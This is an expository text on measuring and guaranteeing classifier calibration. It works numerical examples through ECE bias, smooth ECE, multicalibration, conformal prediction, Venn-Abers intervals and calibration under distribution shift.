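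One common remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. Modern networks give most predictions a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the top bin and leave others almost empty. In simulations based on real image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did. Both methods still require choosing the number of bins. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive the number that minimises a theoretical upper bound on the estimation error for both kinds of bins.

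### Chance error in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above 0 on a finite test. Suppose such a model is right 80% of the time, with every confidence close to 0.8, and 1,000 test cases are split into ten bins of 100. The accuracy in each bin varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

The average size of such a deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.032. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, so positive and negative deviations do not cancel out, and the expected ECE is also about 0.03. It would be about the same if the confidences were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. A single test would usually give an ECE between 0.02 and 0.05, so a published ECE of 0.04 from a test of this size is compatible with perfect calibration.

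This error shrinks with more data and grows with more bins. With 1,000 cases per bin instead of 100, the expected ECE falls to 0.01. If the original 1,000 cases are split into 100 bins of ten, it rises to about 0.10. Researchers therefore have to compromise on bin width, because narrowing the bins to expose real miscalibration also adds false miscalibration.

Chance error can be estimated and subtracted. For the squared gap in each bin, Kumar and colleagues use a correction that meteorologists had already developed:

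corrected squared gap = (confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of predictions in the bin. In the 1,000-prediction example this lowers the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.0034 to 0.0028. The group at 0.60 contributes a slightly negative amount, because its gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. Kumar and colleagues prove that the test data needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only to its square root with it. Going from one bin to 100 then takes about ten times as much data instead of 100 times. Their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, confirmed that the corrected estimates were much closer to the true value, especially with many bins or few images.

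ECE uses plain gaps, not squared ones, and has no such exact correction. Kumar and colleagues simulate the accuracy in each bin many times, estimate how much chance adds to the ECE, and subtract it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster direct calculation. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* instead chooses the number of bins using the fact that accuracy normally rises with confidence. In its experiments, the average size of the bias was about 30% lower than with a corrected estimate, and the method helped most in small samples.

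### The classes not chosen and the direction of the error

ECE as defined so far checks only the confidence in the predicted label. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a system tells a patient there is a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of various other conditions. The system predicts a benign tumour, so ECE checks only the 50%, but the 10% chance of an aggressive cancer may matter more to the patient's treatment.

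Suppose 1,000 patients receive these same figures, and 500 turn out to have benign tumours, 200 aggressive cancer and 300 another condition. The ECE is 0 because the predicted label is right half the time, which matches the system's confidence in it. Yet aggressive cancer is twice as common as the system predicts. Classwise calibration error, also called marginal calibration error, includes this mismatch because it measures the gap for each class separately and then averages the gaps. Here the gaps are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, so the average is about 0.07. Kumar and colleagues also allow weights, so a hospital could count the cancer gap more heavily than the others.

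Classwise error is harder to interpret when there are many classes. Each prediction's probabilities add up to 1, so with 1,000 classes the average probability is 0.001 and the average gap cannot exceed 0.002, however bad the model is. A stricter standard, which Lane calls multiclass calibration, requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Checking it takes far more data, because few predictions have similar lists.

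ECE also has no sign, so an ECE of 0.055 could come from a model that is overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of both, and these need different corrections. Average confidence minus accuracy shows a direction, as does the ratio of average confidence to accuracy, which is 1.07 in the 1,000-prediction example. But opposite errors can cancel out in either figure. Adding up the contributions to ECE from overconfident and underconfident bins separately is safer. For the classifier with groups at 0.9 and 0.7, this splits the ECE of 0.1 into 0.05 of overconfidence and 0.05 of underconfidence. None of these figures shows whether errors cancel out between subgroups, such as younger and older patients with the same confidence.

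### Smooth ECE and distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues argue that the many measures are hard to judge because researchers had never defined what they were supposed to estimate. They propose the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the disease example, moving every 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.5 achieves this, so the distance is at most 0.01. In the 1,000-prediction example, moving each confidence to its group's accuracy changes the predictions by 0.055 on average, so the distance is at most that. ECE is never smaller than this distance, but it can be much larger.

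The distance can't be calculated exactly from predictions and outcomes alone, because it also depends on which inputs received which predictions. Błasiok and colleagues therefore look for measures that stay within certain limits of it, and show that standard ECE and ordinary binning do not. For researchers who still want to use bins, they recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. The sum is a loose upper limit on the distance. With ten bins, the added width is 0.1, almost twice the ECE of the 1,000-prediction example.

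*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) uses this theory to develop a measure, also called smooth ECE, that doesn't use bins. At each confidence level, the measure averages the differences between outcome and confidence over all predictions, giving the most weight to predictions with similar confidence. It then averages the absolute values of these results over all levels. The bandwidth, which an algorithm chooses from the data, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance from each level. Unless the bandwidth is very small, predictions at 0.49 and 0.51 get almost the same weights, so a small change in confidence no longer causes a jump in the measured error.

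Błasiok and Nakkiran think binned ECE has remained popular partly because people can read it off a reliability diagram. Their method comes with a smooth diagram that serves the same purpose, and the thickness of its curve shows where most predictions lie. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that this diagram does not show how informative the confidences are, which made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods. Published values may also be calculated with different settings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with ordinary binned ECE, which somewhat weakens the theoretical guarantee.

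### Scoring open-ended answers

All these measures require knowing whether each prediction was correct. For a multiple-choice question, a program can compare the model's letter with the correct one. For an open question, a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as a reference answer.

The judge's mistakes affect the measured calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 950 are correct. If the judge rejects 5% of the correct answers, perhaps for unusual wording, the measured accuracy is about 0.90 and the model appears overconfident by about 0.05. A larger test set would not remove this error, because the judge would keep making the same mistakes.

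If confidence comes from agreement among samples, researchers also need to group the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, propose a procedure for this called Sem-ECE. They asked each model every question 50 times, used GPT-5.4 to group the answers by meaning, and graded the answers against a reference. The most common meaning counts as the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence. They then computed the ECE as usual, with ten bins.

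Using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share makes the confidence too high. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In 50 samples, one of them will usually lead by chance, and the leader's share will average 0.56 instead of 0.50. Wang and colleagues' second version avoids this by choosing the answer on 25 samples and measuring its share in the other 25, then averaging over ten random splits. This version errs downward, because the first 25 samples sometimes pick an answer that is not the model's most common one. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows, and are negligible when one answer is far ahead.

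Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on three sets of difficult questions. The second version gave a slightly lower ECE than the first in all 15 combinations of model and question set. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.470 with the first version and 0.452 with the second. According to the paper's theory, though, when the two leading answers are moderately far apart, the second version's ECE is lower but less accurate, meaning further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

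The second version of Sem-ECE was lower than the ECE of stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations, which Wang and colleagues count in favour of their method. But Sem-ECE measures the calibration of agreement among a model's samples, so a low value does not show that the percentage the model states is reliable. This matters if a product displays the stated percentage. The researchers also treated any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident, which may have raised the ECE of stated confidence.

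Agreement can be badly miscalibrated too. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48% correctly, while its average agreement was 83.5%. The model's ECE was 0.35 for agreement and 0.20 for stated confidence.

### Which figures to report

No single number covers accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so a useful report gives several. For the 1,000-prediction example, these numbers would be as follows, with approximate 95% intervals.

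| Measure | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.055 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| ECE, three groups | 0.055 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Log loss | 0.493 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

Along with the table, the report should include a reliability diagram that shows the number of predictions in each bin. It should also include classwise errors if anyone will use the probabilities of labels the model did not choose. Readers also need to know the number and type of bins, how the confidence was obtained and, for open-ended answers, who judged them. All the figures apply to the mix of cases in the test set, and a different population may need different weights.

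Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval with the bootstrap. They draw 1,000 predictions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the test includes several answers per question, they should draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead gives a formula for the interval when the measure is the version of ECE that uses squared gaps.

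The bootstrap does not remove the upward bias of ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated model can get an interval that lies entirely above 0. Lane describes a variant, consistency resampling, that can check for this. The researcher keeps the model's confidences but draws new outcomes at random as if the model were calibrated, so a prediction at 0.8 has an 80% chance of being correct. The resulting ECEs are what chance alone would produce. They average about 0.015 for the 1,000-prediction example, so the measured 0.055 is well above chance. For the calibrated model with ten bins of 100, they average about 0.03.

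Two models should be compared by bootstrapping the difference between their scores, using the same resampled cases for both. Wang and colleagues did this for their two versions of Sem-ECE. The second version had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations, but the bootstrap confirmed the difference in only 11.

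## Why a well-calibrated average does not vouch for a single prediction

A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and still report the wrong confidence for every image. Suppose it labels 1,000 test images, 800 clear and 200 blurred, each with a confidence of 0.90.

| Images | Number | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 0.90 | 760 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
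| Blurred | 200 | 0.90 | 140 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 0.90 | 0 |

The classifier's confidence of 0.90 is too low for the clear images and too high for the blurred ones. The clear images have 40 more correct labels than that confidence implies, and the blurred images have 40 fewer. These errors cancel out, so the classifier is right on 90% of all the images and its calibration looks perfect.

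A larger test set would not reveal the problem if a fifth of its images were still blurred. Narrower bins would not help either, because every image has the same confidence. The problem becomes clear once someone separates the images by sharpness. If the classifier were really right on 90% of blurred images, its accuracy on 200 of them would vary around 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, but the observed accuracy is 0.20 lower than that. This check still covers the 200 images as a group, because calibration cannot be evaluated for a single sample, as Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) note in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*.

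### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require calibration separately for clear and blurred images:

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every p and every group g.

A classifier that reported 0.95 for clear images and 0.70 for blurred ones would meet this requirement. Its ECE would still be 0, but its Brier score would improve from 0.090 to 0.080 and its AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.72.

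The same problem can recur inside each group. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a group in which an event is certain for half the members and impossible for the other half. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for the group but wrong for every member. They are concerned with fairness. If a lender gave everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a mortgage, the predictions would be calibrated for the community but would harm the members who are likely to repay.

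### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore propose multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, so a blurred photograph of a bird at night may belong to three of them. The collection can include any group that a simple calculation can pick out from the data, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. The definition allows a small tolerance, α. In each group, after at most a fraction α of its members are left out, the true frequency among cases with the same prediction must be within α of that prediction.

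The algorithm for this first gives every case a probability of 0.5. It then takes each group, sorts the members by their current prediction, and compares the average prediction at each level with the frequency it estimates from labelled data. Where the two differ by too much, it shifts all the predictions at that level by the difference. It repeats the process until the two are close enough at every level in every group.

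Developers can also use this approach to correct an existing model. In the photograph example, the model predicts 0.90 for the blurred images but the frequency is 0.70, so the algorithm would subtract 0.20 from those predictions. It would then add 0.05 to the predictions for the clear images, and no further correction would be needed.

The algorithm eventually stops, even though correcting one group can miscalibrate another that overlaps it. Every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities on average. Correcting the blurred images lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.20², or 0.008, and correcting the clear ones lowers it by 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.002. Each correction must achieve a minimum improvement and the total possible improvement is limited, so the number of corrections is limited.

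The main cost is data. To estimate a group's accuracy at one confidence level with a standard error of 0.02, when that accuracy is about 0.9, takes 225 cases. If the group makes up 1% of all photographs, that means labelling about 22,500 photographs chosen at random. There is also a risk of overfitting, because each correction changes which cases the algorithm compares next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can affect the result. They prove that a sufficient number of labelled cases grows in proportion to

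log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives a sharper result for a different measure, the ECE within groups. If the number of groups may grow as the target error shrinks, halving that error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups, four times is enough.

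Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration can be achieved with an increase in average squared error of less than 6α. For α = 0.01 this limit is 0.06, which is large compared with a Brier score of 0.09. A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. If none of them depends on sharpness, the algorithm may leave the model's confidence on the blurred images at 0.90.

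### Choosing the group for a case

A photograph belongs to many groups, and the classifier's accuracy on each may support a different confidence. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of blurred images but 96% of images from a certain camera. A blurred image from that camera is naturally compared with other blurred images from the same camera, but the test set may contain only four. If the classifier got three of them right, its estimated accuracy is 0.75, with a standard error of more than 0.2. Narrowing the group further, by details such as the subject and the time of day, eventually leaves a single image, on which accuracy can only be 0 or 1.

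Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach discussed in 1949. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. A forecaster can use the death rate in a group Alice belongs to, but she belongs to many groups with different death rates.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration within groups does not solve this problem, because anyone with a general method for finding the right group could look up its frequency and would not need calibration. The paper also considers that defenders of calibration could reply that calibration within groups only has to make scores mean the same thing for each group on average. This is a weaker claim than saying that a score means the same thing for each person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities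 as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem. It treats probabilities as the predictions of models and attributes the difficulty to theories that assume each event has a unique true probability.

This philosophical dispute makes little difference to testing. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* points out that data can prove a model wrong if its average prediction for a large group does not match the outcomes. The 200 blurred images are enough to reject 0.90 for blurred images, but they do not show that 0.70 is the right probability for each of them.

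### Why no sample can certify every input

A user might want a range for the probability that the classifier is right on one particular image, from a method whose ranges contain the true probability 95% of the time. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that when inputs essentially never repeat exactly, as with photographs, no method can provide useful ranges of this kind without assumptions about the data.

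Two different classifiers could both average 90% accuracy. The first has a 0.9 chance of being right on every image. The second is certain to be right on 90% of images and certain to be wrong on the rest, with no pattern to which are which. Each image appears only once and gives only one outcome, so samples of their results look the same. For the second classifier, the true probability for each image is 0 or 1, so a correct range must include that value. Because the method cannot tell the two classifiers apart, its ranges must often extend to 0 or 1 for the first one too.

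Barber derives a formula for the minimum width. If the true probability is 0.9 for every image, 95% ranges must be at least 0.75 wide on average, however large the sample is.

Some assumptions can allow narrower ranges. One is that similar inputs have similar probabilities, which lets a method learn about one image from others like it. Another is that the inputs take a limited number of values, as on a form with a few tick boxes. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the ranges can then shrink as the sample grows, even when there are more possible inputs than cases in the sample. If an assumption is false, however, the guarantee that depends on it may fail.

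### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a different kind of promise. It returns a set of labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled cases that played no part in training. With 99 of these calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. **Score.** For each calibration case, calculate how badly the model did on the correct label. A common score, which *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) gives as an example, is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to that label.
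2. **Quantile.** Sort the 99 scores and find the threshold. Its position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the allowed share of misses. Here this is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. **Set.** For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, this means every label with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives "husky" 0.52, "wolf" 0.41 and "fox" 0.07, the set is {husky, wolf}.

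The guarantee depends on ranking the scores. When the new case's score for its correct label is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, assuming no ties. The set contains the correct label if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). It does not require a good model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the guarantee holds even for an uninformative score, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

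The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 99 calibration cases, the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the correct label varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. This share can also differ between groups of new cases. If a fifth of the images are blurred, prediction sets that contain the correct label for 95% of clear images and 70% of blurred ones still meet the 90% target. A prediction set with only one label is not necessarily 90% likely to be right, because the guarantee does not apply separately to sets of each size.

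In an example from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), a doctor gives each patient a likely range for their blood pressure after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the others.

A 95% guarantee for every patient, given that person's age, family history and symptoms, would be better. Barber and colleagues restate a proof, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that no method can offer a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions. When exact combinations of features do not recur, a method with this guarantee must give almost every patient a range with infinite expected width. Otherwise the method could fail if outcomes changed abruptly at one patient's exact combination of features, and no finite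 sample can rule out such a change.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, which is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A simple solution is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, 0.5% of all patients is at most 5% of that group. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution, which usually gives much wider ranges than 95% coverage needs.

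Useful guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups that researchers choose in advance. For example, they could calculate separate thresholds for clear and blurred images. If 20 of the 99 calibration images are blurred, the threshold for blurred images is the 19th smallest of their 20 scores. With fewer than nine blurred images, the method would have to include every label. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among the groups that contain the case. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, including one that assumes a particular form for the distribution of the scores.

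### Venn-Abers intervals

Venn-Abers prediction returns two probabilities instead of one. Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced it in *Venn-Abers Predictors* for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The method builds on isotonic regression, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, assuming only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Isotonic regression groups calibration cases with neighbouring scores into steps and sets each step's probability to the share of its cases that are positive.

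The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the method adds the patient to the calibration data twice, once as healthy and once as having pneumonia. Suppose the patient's score falls between two steps. The lower step contains nine calibration patients, six of them with pneumonia, and the upper step contains seven, five of them with pneumonia. If counted as healthy, the patient joins the lower step, where six of ten patients then have pneumonia, so the probability of pneumonia is p₀ = 0.60. If counted as having pneumonia, the patient joins the upper step, where six of eight then have it, so the probability is p₁ = 0.75.

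The interval is therefore [0.60, 0.75]. If a user needs a single figure, Vovk and Petej recommend

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 0.75 / (1 − 0.60 + 0.75) = 0.65.

This is slightly closer to 0.5 than the midpoint, 0.675. It minimises the largest extra log loss the user could incur from not knowing which of the two probabilities to use. It is never exactly 0 or 1, so it cannot produce an infinite log loss. In Vovk and Petej's experiments, ordinary isotonic regression always gave at least one test case an infinite loss.

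The original method retrains the model for each possible answer to each new case. Vovk and Petej also tested a version that trains only once on the same data. It did about as well on nine small data sets, but they show that it can lose the guarantee. *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) builds its explanations with a version that sets aside some data for calibration, so it trains the model only once and keeps the guarantee.

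Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two Venn-Abers probabilities is perfectly calibrated: p₁ if the patient turns out to have pneumonia and p₀ if not. Nobody knows which one applies until the diagnosis is known. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the interval as a prediction of the probability given the model's score, and says only that it contains a calibrated prediction. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability. This cannot be right if it means the probability for the individual patient. Barber proved that assumption-free ranges for individual probabilities cannot narrow quickly as the calibration set grows, but Venn-Abers intervals do, as *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes.

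If the 1,000 test images in the blurred-photograph example, all with a score of 0.90, serve as the calibration set, a new image gets p₀ = 900/1,001 and p₁ = 901/1,001. The interval is only 0.001 wide and centred almost exactly on 0.90, even for a blurred image. A narrow interval means there is enough data about cases with that score, and a wide one means there may not be.

### What a user can infer from one confidence figure

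Suppose a user sees a photograph with a label and a confidence of 0.90. If the classifier is calibrated on similar photographs, with a similar share of blurred ones, and the user knows nothing else about this one, 0.90 is a reasonable probability to act on. The confidence does not show whether this label is right, or whether this photograph is harder to classify than most.

A user who can see that the photograph is blurred knows something relevant that the confidence does not reflect. If the developer has published the accuracy for blurred images, which is 0.70, that figure is better to use than 0.90, although it is still an average over easier and harder blurred images. Without it, the user has reason to doubt the 0.90 but cannot tell how much to lower it.

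This can change what the user should do. Suppose a human check costs $1 and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs $5. A check is then worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 0.2. A user who relies on 0.90 for every photograph checks none of the 1,000, and the 100 errors cost $500. Checking only the blurred photographs costs $200 and leaves 40 errors among the clear ones, which cost another $200, for a total of $400.

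## Why calibration measured on one dataset can fail in deployment

Calibration is a property of a model and a distribution of cases together, so a change in either can destroy it. Take the photograph classifier that reports 0.90 for every image. On its test set, where a fifth of the images were blurred, it was right 90% of the time. Suppose people then use it mostly at night, and only 40% of their images are clear while 60% are blurred. The classifier is still right on 95% of clear images and 70% of blurred ones, so its accuracy is

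0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80.

The model's confidence is still 0.90, so it is now overconfident by 10 percentage points, and its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.10 although nobody has changed the model. If b is the share of blurred images, the model's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.25b, which equals its confidence of 0.90 only when b is 0.2.

A classifier that reported 0.95 for clear images and 0.70 for blurred ones would have stayed calibrated, because its average confidence would have fallen to 0.80 along with its accuracy. But reporting a different confidence for each type of image protects it only against a change in the share of blurred images. If the blurred images also became darker and its accuracy on them fell to 60%, its confidence of 0.70 would be too high.

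### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs, P(input), between the old and new data, while the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(outcome | input), stays the same. A larger share of blurred photographs in the new data is an example. Covariate shift makes a model overconfident if it increases the share of inputs on which confidence was already too high, and underconfident if it increases the share on which confidence was too low. A model that gave every input its true probability would stay calibrated under any covariate shift.

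In label shift, some outcomes become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, pneumonia is rarer among people who come for a routine check than among patients in a chest clinic. If a classifier developed at the clinic is used for routine checks, it will be overconfident when it predicts pneumonia and underconfident when it predicts no pneumonia.

In concept shift, the probability of an outcome changes for the same input. For example, a hospital might adopt a stricter definition of a disease, so that fewer patients with the same measurements receive the diagnosis. Even a model that had given the right probability for every input would then be wrong, and no one could detect the change from the inputs alone.

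A move to a new hospital can involve all three. The names also vary. For example, Dong and colleagues use "label shift" for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Knowing which kind of shift has occurred matters because each correction relies on a different assumption. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, therefore tests covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses. It does not conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed just because one correction fails.

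### Correcting for a different base rate

If the only change is label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds of disease given the X-ray = base odds of disease × likelihood ratio.

The base odds come from how common the disease is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an X-ray is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Under label shift the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the base odds change, so

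new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

Suppose half the patients in the training data have the disease, and the model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of having it. The old odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, and the old base odds are 1. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the base odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. The new odds are therefore 4 × 1/19 = 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or 0.17.

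Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose the model gives 0.80 to 400 of 1,000 patients with the disease and to 100 of 1,000 without it. Of the 500 patients given 0.80, 400 (80%) have the disease. Among 2,000 patients at the clinic, 100 have the disease and 1,900 do not. At the same rates, the model gives 0.80 to 40 patients with the disease and 190 without it, so 40 of the 230 patients given 0.80 (17%) have the disease.

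Without the correction, the model predicts disease for these patients with a confidence of 0.80 but is right 17% of the time. The correction changes the prediction to no disease, with a confidence of 0.83. The uncorrected model is underconfident for patients to whom it gives a 0.20 probability of disease. It predicts no disease for them with a confidence of 0.80, but at the clinic this is right about 99% of the time.

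The correction changes every probability but keeps the patients in the same order. The AUROC for ranking patients with the disease above those without it therefore stays the same under label shift and cannot be used to detect that the probabilities have become wrong. The correction works only if someone knows the new base rate and patients with the disease look the same in both places. If the clinic sees earlier and milder cases, the likelihood ratio changes too.

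### When a shift leaves calibration intact

Dong and colleagues prove exactly when covariate shift leaves a model's accuracy unchanged at every confidence level. They call this the expectation consistency condition. For every confidence p,

average of P(correct | input) over old inputs with confidence p = average of P(correct | input) over new inputs with confidence p.

The photograph classifier does not meet this condition, because its average accuracy at confidence 0.90 falls from 0.90 to 0.80. It would meet the condition if users photographed dogs instead of birds, provided that a fifth of the images were still blurred and accuracy depended only on sharpness. The inputs as a whole can therefore change a great deal without affecting calibration.

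The condition preserves miscalibration as well as calibration. In an example from the paper, each input is a single number. The old inputs are centred on −0.5 and the new ones on 0.5, but the model's output and the true probability depend only on the input's distance from 0. The model outputs 0.75 for both −1 and 1, although the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes 1 more common and −1 less common, but the output for these inputs is 0.25 too high both before and after.

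Checking the condition requires the true probabilities for the new inputs, which are hard to estimate without new labels. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an extra output layer trained on the old data, then train the network to satisfy the condition. In one experiment, they trained LeNet-5, a small network, on two sets of handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its ECE was 0.619, and temperature scaling fitted to the handwritten digits lowered this only to 0.613. Their method lowered it to 0.215, while training with labels from the house numbers gave an ECE of 0.010.

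### Experiments with corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues published the best-known early study of the problem, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, in 2019. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup messages, advertising data and DNA sequences, then tested them on altered or unfamiliar data. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In Criteo, a dataset recording whether people clicked on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones.

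They compared an ordinary network with several methods meant to give more reliable confidence estimates. Temperature scaling adjusted confidence using a single number, which they set on undistorted data. Ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks. Dropout switched off random parts of one network and averaged the results of many runs. The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions of each dataset, and then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

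| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |

Calibration got worse with every method tested as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling helped on distorted images, but less than ensembles did, and it made calibration worse on the Criteo advertising data. Ensembles did best on most measures, although their ECE on Criteo was no better than an ordinary network's. Most of the benefit of ensembles came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium or high levels of shift, so the benefit does not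 seem to come from size alone.

Some inputs have no correct label. When Ovadia and colleagues showed letters to classifiers trained on digits, most methods still gave high confidence. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) found a similar problem with intensive care records. The researchers trained models to predict deaths in hospital, then multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, and most models became less uncertain. They also left groups of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment. Newborns were the only group that the models' uncertainty distinguished from familiar patients. These tests measured recognition of unfamiliar patients, not calibration, but a model that does not lower its confidence for such patients will be overconfident if it makes more mistakes on them.

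### Newer models and realistic shifts

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results for 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration still got worse as image distortion increased, but more slowly in two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images, but better calibrated on heavily distorted images.

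Minderer and colleagues also found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs also had the best combination on several shifted datasets. They compared different model designs, while Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared ways of obtaining confidence from similar networks, so the two seemingly contradictory findings can both hold. A good score on ordinary data may therefore help in choosing between designs, but it does not show that a correction will still work on shifted data.

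Both studies relied heavily on artificial distortions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used more realistic changes, such as new scanners, hospitals, laboratory stains and locations. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Models that started from a foundation model, which has already been trained on a large and varied collection of data, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. After a further test, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training and not to the models' size. Minderer and colleagues had found that more of this earlier training had no consistent effect on calibration, but they varied the amount within one family of models and tested on ordinary ImageNet images.

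Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on the original data. This can happen with temperature scaling because a temperature high enough for difficult new images will make the model underconfident on familiar ones. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simple ones.

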